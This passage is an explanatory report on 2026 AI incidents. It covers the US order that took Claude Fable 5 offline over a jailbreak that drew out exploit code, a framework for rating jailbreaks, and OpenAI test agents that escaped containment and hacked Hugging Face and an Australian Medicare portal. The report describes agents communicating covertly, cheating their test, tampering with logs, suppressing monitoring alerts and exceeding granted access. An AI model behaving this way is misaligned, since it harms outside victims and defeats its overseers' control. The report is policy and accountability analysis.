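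The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A user's location is a poor guide to nationality, since someone logging in from Chicago may be a French engineer. Checking is even harder for business customers, because one company account can serve thousands of employees, and automated tools send requests with no person typing them. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might have to control this indirect use as well. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but US export rules can penalise a company even for unintentional violations, so shutting everyone out was the safest way to comply.

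Export controls were a poor fit for the stated problem, because a working jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign users, the order would have left American criminals free to use the jailbreak. But officials had been asking Anthropic to take the model offline, and no federal statute set out how the government could recall an AI model, so Commerce may have used the power it had. If so, the order did what officials wanted only because Anthropic couldn't comply without taking the model offline for everyone.

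### The effect on customers, partners and staff

Anthropic said it had deployed Claude Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available, so most users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which is weaker but still capable. Switching was a minor inconvenience for someone using Claude to draft letters.

Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that could send requests to either model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest model. It also advised them to check, before switching, whether customer contracts, data rules or industry regulations allowed the substitute. Few companies can have built much on Fable 5 in three days, which probably limited the damage. The same order against a model businesses had used for a year would have been far more disruptive.

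The Glasswing organisations lost Mythos 5, which they were using to protect software. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Foreign partners were still waiting when Commerce lifted the controls four days later. The order did not cover Anthropic's earlier models, so the partners could presumably still look for flaws with Mythos Preview, though it was not as good as Mythos 5.

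The order affected the work of Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements how many people it affected. AI companies hire researchers from around the world, so the order may have kept some of the people who knew the safeguards best from testing the repair.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). They have a point even if the jailbreak was serious. A European bank that depends on an American model now knows that one US department can cut off its access in an evening without notifying or consulting the bank.

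Ma (2026), in *'It's not a jailbreak'*, reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, worried that AI developers might react by keeping more models to themselves and being less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. The loss of candour seems more serious. Officials depend on developers and outside researchers to tell them about most jailbreaks, and those people have now seen one report lead to the shutdown of a major product within about a day.

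### How dangerous the finding was

The administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. CNAS also says that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5, apparently to extract information useful for cyberattacks. The government feared more broadly that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse advanced models. That fear explains why officials wanted to act quickly, but readers can learn little from it about this jailbreak, and officials are not known to have published a technical account of it.

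Anthropic confirmed that the method had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

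These results come from the company with the most to lose, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could have repeated the tests. No one has publicly contradicted the results. If they are right, the order took almost no capability away from foreign attackers, who could have done the same things with models that stayed on sale.

The tests show less about what else the method could have done. They cover the flaws in Amazon's report, some or all of which were already known, and a model may find a known flaw more easily than a new one. An attacker would have used the method on other software. Anthropic says the method was too narrow to unlock anything worse, but nobody outside the company can check this from the published results. Officials who had seen a safeguard fail on easy flaws could reasonably ask whether harder ones would also get past it.

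Anthropic's account also changed slightly. On 12 June it wrote that the demonstration had identified a small number of minor flaws, but did not mention the exploit code, which it disclosed on 30 June. In an early July document on its safeguards, Anthropic listed developing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 was supposed to block. The exploit code may have been too simple to count, since any of the other models could write it. Still, if the model wrote exploit code of any kind, describing the work as "routine defensive" understates it.

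Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the findings and sided with Anthropic, saying that this was not a jailbreak at all and that the prompts had drawn out abilities defenders need. Anthropic had shown her the paper, so she may not have seen whatever else the government had. But her judgement is worth more than most of the commentary, because few of the other outsiders who argued about the paper had read it.

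The government also seems to have treated other models differently. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, but no similar order against OpenAI is publicly known. A universal jailbreak is a much worse failure of safeguards than a narrow one, but it could still be less dangerous if the model is weaker. Officials would presumably defend the difference on those grounds.

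On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument. Later testing is also mildly reassuring. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models in July and found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then, so this result can't establish how good they were in June.

### Amazon's role and the reports of Chinese use

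It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered its findings. Fortune reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the government. A source told Politico that the government had first asked the company for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it does not share the details. This statement fits Politico's account better but does not confirm it.

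Whether officials asked for Amazon's opinion or Amazon approached them unprompted affects how one reads its motives. The company has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. It also develops AI models that compete with Claude. If officials asked, a truthful answer needs no further explanation. If Amazon approached them, people will want to know whether it told Anthropic first and gave the company time to respond.

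The finding doesn't seem to have gone through anything like the coordinated disclosure used for software flaws. On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the decision. A developer can often repair a classifier in days or weeks, so a short period of private notice could have avoided most of the disruption. Officials might answer that Anthropic had refused their request to take the model down in the meantime. According to Politico, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was too limited to justify taking it down.

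The claim that China was involved has even less public support. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, but Semafor could not establish why. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company, and that it blocks access from inside China. The block is weak evidence against Chinese involvement, since a determined user can connect through another country, and a group linked to the Chinese state had already used Claude Code for a hacking campaign.

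The officials' silence is more telling, because a warning would have let Anthropic search its records for the group. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Officials may have kept quiet to protect an intelligence source, or because their suspicion was too weak to pass on.

### The terms for lifting the controls

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

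That last claim matters because a person can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But 99 blocked requests from one account would be conspicuous, so the classifier works much better with monitoring than alone.

The new classifier also interrupts more people doing ordinary programming. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a low error rate can affect many users. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests use the method, and the classifier blocks 99 of them. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attempt it catches. Some of those requests will come from programmers trying to make their software safer.

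The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did say this about the old safeguards, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, which had shut down the model those safeguards protected. But Anthropic is the only public source for the statement, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have one bad gap.

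In a letter seen by Reuters and summarised by Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The first condition is very broad, so Anthropic got its product back with little protection against losing it again.

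Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before release. Anthropic staff will help the testers. The company also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for testing, and provide computing capacity for joint research. Much of this extends an existing arrangement, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

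Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme that lets developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The Fable 5 episode gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite the best one.

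By the start of July, Anthropic had filed with the SEC to go public, and Bove pointed out that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the offering. Investors would have to consider that the government could take Anthropic's best product off the market before the company could argue its case.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Anthropic wanted developers and governments to agree on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and published a first draft within days of Fable 5's return. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists the four factors it uses:

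| Factor | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | What can a user now get from the model that was unavailable or blocked before? |
| Capability scope | How wide-ranging or potent is the extra help? |
| Ease of deployment | How simple is it to put the jailbreak to use? |
| Ease of discovery | How readily could other people come across the method and repeat it? |

According to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each factor gets a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The ceiling prevents a jailbreak that unlocks nothing new from getting a high rating merely because it is easy and well known. The floor prevents one that unlocks something very dangerous from getting a trivial rating merely because it is narrow or hard to use.

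This seems the right factor to single out, because it is close to added capability, which determines how much harm a leak can do. Raters compare the jailbroken model with the tools available at the time, so a rating can fall even if the jailbreak stays the same.

Anthropic's July draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. The draft assumes that no other tool could have found it before then, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

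### Two ratings of the Amazon finding

Nobody has published an official rating of the Amazon finding, so the scores below are illustrative. One column shows the scores if Anthropic's account is correct. The other shows them if the method would also have worked on harder targets and found some flaws that other widely available models miss.

| Factor | Anthropic's account | A more worried account |
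|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
| Simple total out of 12 | 5 | 8 |

The scores for ease are the same in both columns because the two accounts largely agree on it. Amazon's researchers were skilled, but they had their result within about two days of the release, so other skilled people could probably have found it too. Moussouris more or less called the prompts ordinary, which also suggests that many people could have used them.

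Adding up the scores would be misleading. On Anthropic's account the finding unlocks nothing, yet it would get 5 points out of 12, only three fewer than on the worried account. Capability gain should instead cap the rating, so that a score of 0 puts the finding at the bottom of the scale whatever its other scores are. On the worried account, a gain of 2 would keep the rating off the bottom even if the method turned out to be hard to find. The dispute between Anthropic and the government is therefore almost entirely about the capability-gain score.

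Even the pessimistic scores would only weakly support withdrawing the model from everyone. They describe a jailbreak that Anthropic should fix urgently, perhaps blocking more security requests until it does. An official who scored the gain at 3 and believed that a hostile state was already using the method could defend a shutdown, but would need evidence about the state's activity, which is not one of the four factors.

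### What raters still have to decide

The hardest judgement is what to compare the jailbroken model with. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that anyone could use, including its own. That is sensible for a single finding, but small increases in danger can add up over many jailbreaks, just as they can when each new model is compared only with those already released.

Raters must also decide whether to score what a report demonstrates or what the jailbreak could plausibly do. Scoring the demonstration is more objective, but it rewards a developer for acting before anybody has fully explored the jailbreak. Scoring the potential invites speculation, since frightened officials can nearly always imagine a worse use. In Anthropic's July draft, raters could raise the calculated level if it seemed to understate the real risk, but could never lower it. This is a cautious compromise, though it leaves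 the most important decision to the raters.

A developer has an interest in low scores, especially now that a high one might take its product offline, while a competitor or a researcher who wants credit for an important discovery has an interest in high ones. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency should receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from different developers. Such testing would have answered the main question about the Amazon finding within days, without relying on Anthropic's word. The agencies would need enough staff, because such reports may be common. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

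CNAS also proposes a different set of four factors. One of them, depth, asks whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. The Forum doesn't score depth separately, although a rater could count it under scope. Depth matters because a hacker gains much more from a model that will complete a whole attack than from one that answers a single forbidden question.

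CNAS lists possible responses to a jailbreak, from fixing that one jailbreak, to restricting the model to people who prove their identity, to ending public access. Anthropic says it will immediately begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The Forum designed its ratings to help organisations decide what to fix first, which is much easier than deciding when to recall a product. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026, and the Commerce Department doesn't have to use the result.

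## OpenAI's hacking test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. No outsider is known to have obtained OpenAI's models, but the incident had an identifiable victim, unlike the Amazon finding about Claude Fable 5.

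OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its hacking test to the incident there. It was much slower to tell the Australian government about a similar case. Anthropic, Meta and Google also admitted to incidents. Most of the laws that might apply require the organisation that suffers a break-in to report it, so the developers could largely choose whether to tell anyone.

### From the first alerts to the admission

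The models ran as agents, meaning each worked through a task by itself over many steps, using software tools. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
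| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's staff find similar activity in a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 and 6 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and tells the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw they used |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
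| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of noticing the intruder. The disclosure reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials but had not tampered with the company's public models. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. It promised to contact anyone affected and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work much like passwords. The company knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. It was right to publish before finding out, because users could protect themselves without knowing.

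Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders. This is a sensible remedy, but such access would be more useful before an attack.

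On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's systems led its staff to start shutting down the hacking tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. After the two companies shared their findings, there was little doubt that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in.

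Accounts differ on how much credit OpenAI and Hugging Face each deserve for the discovery. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI realised its products were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Both accounts are partly right. OpenAI's alert did not depend on Hugging Face's announcement, and its staff would probably have found the credentials anyway. But Hugging Face had removed the agents about a week earlier, and without its defences the agents might have had that week to go further.

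### The updates and the August reports

OpenAI published its first statement within a day of making the connection, when it still knew little. It described the test environment as highly isolated and did not mention that staff had found agents in control of part of it two weeks earlier. The statement's writers may not have known this yet. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had used logins exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners.

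The same update said that no model planned for release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not withdrawn this statement, but its August report adds that a model from the same family as its next release, Astra, regained control of one of OpenAI's internal services on 19 July. The two models had different training in the later stages, so the statement was accurate, but it was so narrow that few readers would have guessed that a model related to Astra had done this.

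OpenAI was under pressure to publish more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, and for details that the industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published the details on 26 August, but it is not known to have agreed to provide the $100 million.

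The August report is unusually candid for a company that was already facing investigations. OpenAI disclosed that the on-call staff who looked into the June alert had advised that the test did not need to stop. It also disclosed that it restarted hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the internal service. Staff had fixed the flaw they knew about, but by the next day agents had found another. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which seems to understate the problem, at least for July.

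OpenAI says it missed the warnings partly because of how it classified problems. Its staff treated the takeover as a software security incident, followed their existing routine for such incidents, and notified JFrog within a day. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see the significance of agents coordinating with one another. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of model behaviour its staff must escalate, who responds, and who decides whether to notify other organisations.

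Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a joint report the same day. METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research studies how to control models that may not follow instructions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI had a say in what they published, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report.

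In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents on the unauthorised message board at about 1,200. The agents worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages. Greenblatt's figure for the number of agents is more reliable because it comes from one of the investigators.

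That count covers 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. It leaves out May and June, when agents first learned to communicate and staff missed the early warnings. OpenAI's own report covers those months, but no outsider has examined them in the same way. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations after incidents like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Six days was enough to describe what the agents did, but probably not to establish which part of their training caused it.

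### The Medicare portal

In August OpenAI learned that its models had also got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told Australia on 10 September, and the case became public later that month. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes an allegation, apparently about the same case, that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

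If so, Australia heard about it 10 to 14 weeks after it happened. Part of the delay is excusable because OpenAI did not yet know. But OpenAI then waited at least ten more days, and perhaps as many as 40, depending on when in August it learned of it. It may have wanted to find out what the models had reached before alarming a government, but it could have sent a short first notice, as it did with Hugging Face based on a few matching credentials.

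OpenAI had more reason to hurry in the Hugging Face case than in the Medicare case. Hugging Face had announced the break-in and gone to the FBI, and it held evidence pointing to an OpenAI server, so OpenAI would have gained very little by staying silent. The Australian government is not known to have noticed anything, so the Medicare case is a better guide to how quickly OpenAI tells a victim who would not otherwise find out. However, it is only one case, and OpenAI was reviewing a lot of activity at the time.

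The delay also held up the people best placed to judge the harm. Australian privacy law requires an agency that suspects a serious data breach to take reasonable steps to assess it within 30 days, but that period can't begin until someone gives the agency reason to suspect one.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it reported that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. An analysis of American computer-crime law on Mondaq notes that two of the three organisations had not detected the activity. They would probably never have known about it if Anthropic had not looked.

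Meta then disclosed that a misconfiguration had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company. According to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026), The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, and Google confirmed it. The public therefore learned of the hacks about four months later, and only because a newspaper reported them. Google may have told the three companies earlier, in which case the delay would matter much less.

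In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that models had escaped, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google, Meta and others did not prove they had no such incidents. The warning proved right about two months later. The same caution applies to several other developers that have still reported nothing.

The number of cases each developer has reported is very little evidence of which is the most careful, so it would be a mistake to rank them by it. A company that reads through months of test records will find more cases than one that waits for complaints. Companies also count different things, such as organisations affected or times agents left the test environment. The totals give some indication of how often this happens across the industry, but only as a minimum.

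A developer that voluntarily discloses an incident knows what its models did and can tell a victim what to check, much as FireEye did for possible targets of its stolen tools. It can also do this before anyone proves a violation. But the developer decides how hard to look, how much to publish and when. It doesn't have that control over a press report, but a press report depends on a leak and usually contains less that a victim can use.

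Anthropic's search shows that one company's candour can encourage another's. What happened to OpenAI afterwards may encourage the opposite.

### The lawsuits and inquiries

The incident was already damaging OpenAI's reputation before the August reports. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) put the cost to the company in the millions. The incident also disrupted OpenAI's research. The company stopped all work on 25 July with the model mainly responsible, and put stricter limits on its test systems.

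State officials acted first. In a letter sent at the start of August, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). On 24 August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information. In his press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), he accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The alerts and fixes that OpenAI described two days later suggest that the lack was not complete, but they also show that the oversight failed.

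In September Senator Josh Hawley, who had also questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC's investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the break-in can't have prompted it. Neither the FTC nor Hawley was known to have announced findings by December 2026.

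By the end of September, OpenAI also faced a private lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Anthropic was warning at the same time that liability for autonomous AI's actions was still an open legal question. A private plaintiff can seek compensation, which the states' letter did not, but would have to link a particular loss to the agents' actions.

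California brought the most important case. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, claiming that it had violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports his allegations that the incident was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models.

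Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may not have gone beyond OpenAI's own computers. The public can't tell how many stayed there because, according to Bonta, OpenAI has not provided detailed information on dozens of them.

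OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared "to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also lists steps he said the company had taken since July, including publishing detailed reports, commissioning independent ones and strengthening its safeguards. Other developers have had such incidents, so his complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue is fair, but it is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI was careless.

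Based on OpenAI's own report, the claim about foreseeability looks fairly strong for the days after 5 July. The company knew that agents in this test had taken over one of its services, and it restarted such tests two days later. The claim is weaker for the weeks before, and nobody could reasonably have predicted that Hugging Face would be the target. OpenAI can also point out that the agents used previously unknown flaws, although finding such flaws was more or less the purpose of the test.

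The nuisance claim is harder to predict. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the known damage so far has been to one company and a handful of account holders. California argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users generally. Local governments in the state used the same doctrine against former lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but lead paint was already in a great many homes by then.

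The lawsuit probably threatens OpenAI's research more than its finances. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person whom a misleading statement reached. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes the court order he is seeking, which would require secure test environments and monitoring. Such an order could slow OpenAI's research while its competitors carried on as before.

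By December 2026 no court was known to have ruled on any of this. Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company supplied the figure of 80, and Bonta also cites its October report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A developer's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to search old test records, which would harm organisations that don't know their systems were entered. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by lowering penalties for developers that disclose promptly, while still pursuing the claim over the original carelessness.

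### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without permission. The case would be simple if a person at OpenAI had done what the agents did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes him and explains why that replacement doesn't work in court.

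Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the company did not know that they had. An AI model can't be a defendant, and no court has decided whether a model's apparent intentions count as its developer's. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a charge under current law.

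Part of the law covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage as a result. The Mondaq analysis suggests that a prosecutor could use this provision against a company that disabled safeguards on a capable hacking model while leaving the model a route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and that intent is missing here.

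The precedents the analysis cites have the same difficulty. In 1991 an appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and done far more damage than he intended. In 2021 a court let a case go ahead against Porsche's American business over a remote update that allegedly harmed customers' cars. Morris and Porsche both sent software to other people's machines on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying, though not hard enough, to keep its agents away from them.

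Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that after several incidents a developer can no longer claim it did not know its models could attack outsiders. His argument is persuasive about negligence and probably about recklessness, but less so about intent, because a developer can know that something may happen again without meaning it to. A developer that kept running the same test after its agents had begun attacking outsiders would be much closer to intent.

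Federal officials have not sounded eager to test the theory. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Hawley the bureau should go after people who create such models in order to commit crimes. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who violates criminal law. An executive order from June directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

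Civil law is a better fit because a negligence claim does not require intent. A victim would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and caused a loss. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked, although he was not sure the comparison was fair. American courts generally make the owners of wild animals pay for the harm the animals do, even if the owner was careful. No court has extended that rule to AI agents, but doing so would give developers a strong reason to contain their agents more securely.

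Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI developers were asking for exemptions from liability and should not get them. Hugging Face is not known to have sued. It worked with OpenAI on the investigation and may value access to OpenAI's models and computing resources more than damages that could take years to win.

### Who has to report such an incident

Several sets of rules could apply after a break-in like this one, and they bind different parties:

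| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data-protection law (GDPR) | A security failure that exposes personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data tells its regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Could bind Hugging Face, if such data was involved |
| EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive | A significant incident at an organisation it covers | That organisation tells a national authority | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report in a month | Unclear whether it covers Hugging Face |
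| California's data-breach law | An intruder gets certain unencrypted personal information | The organisation tells the residents affected | 30 days after discovery | Could bind Hugging Face, if such data was involved |
| US securities rules | A cyber incident that matters to investors | A listed company tells the public | Four working days after deciding that it matters | Neither company had listed shares |
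| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | The AI developer tells the state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery | In force, but reportedly not triggered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The AI developer tells the state | 72 hours | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, which under the code includes a serious cyberattack | The AI developer tells the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the code, five days for a cyberattack | In force, but the EU could not yet enforce it |

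An intrusion can count as a breach under data-protection law even if the intruder was not a person. According to a second Mondaq analysis, of British and European law, the GDPR defines a breach by the failure of security and its consequences, and includes accidents. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, and it can send further details later. If Hugging Face became aware on 13 July and personal data was involved, it had until 16 July to report the breach. It made its announcement that day, while still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

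These duties fall on the victim, which may know less than the developer whose agents broke in. In Anthropic's case, two of the three victims did not know about the break-ins. A law whose deadline starts when the victim becomes aware of a break-in does not help a victim that never finds out.

The securities rule would have applied to OpenAI if its shares had been publicly traded, because the agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the incident mattered to investors. Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded, but the hacking of a few outsiders may well be too minor to matter to investors in companies that large. The rule protects shareholders, and it helps other people only when their interests coincide with those of shareholders.

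SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed at developers of the most powerful AI models, but it covers only "critical safety incidents". These include catastrophic harm, as well as loss of control over a model or theft of its weights if either kills or injures someone. Nobody is known to have been physically injured in the Hugging Face break-in. KQED reports that the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

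The exclusion may be narrower than that. It is part of a separate reporting trigger, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking skill, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't cover tampering with logs and communicating in secret. The state would still have to show the greater risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting. A cautious company might have reported anyway, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

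Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to the state, not the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished. The law fit the incident poorly, which may be one reason Bonta sued under much older and more general rules.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline would help after an incident that both laws cover, but the RAISE Act's triggers are so similar that it probably would not have required a report about Hugging Face either.

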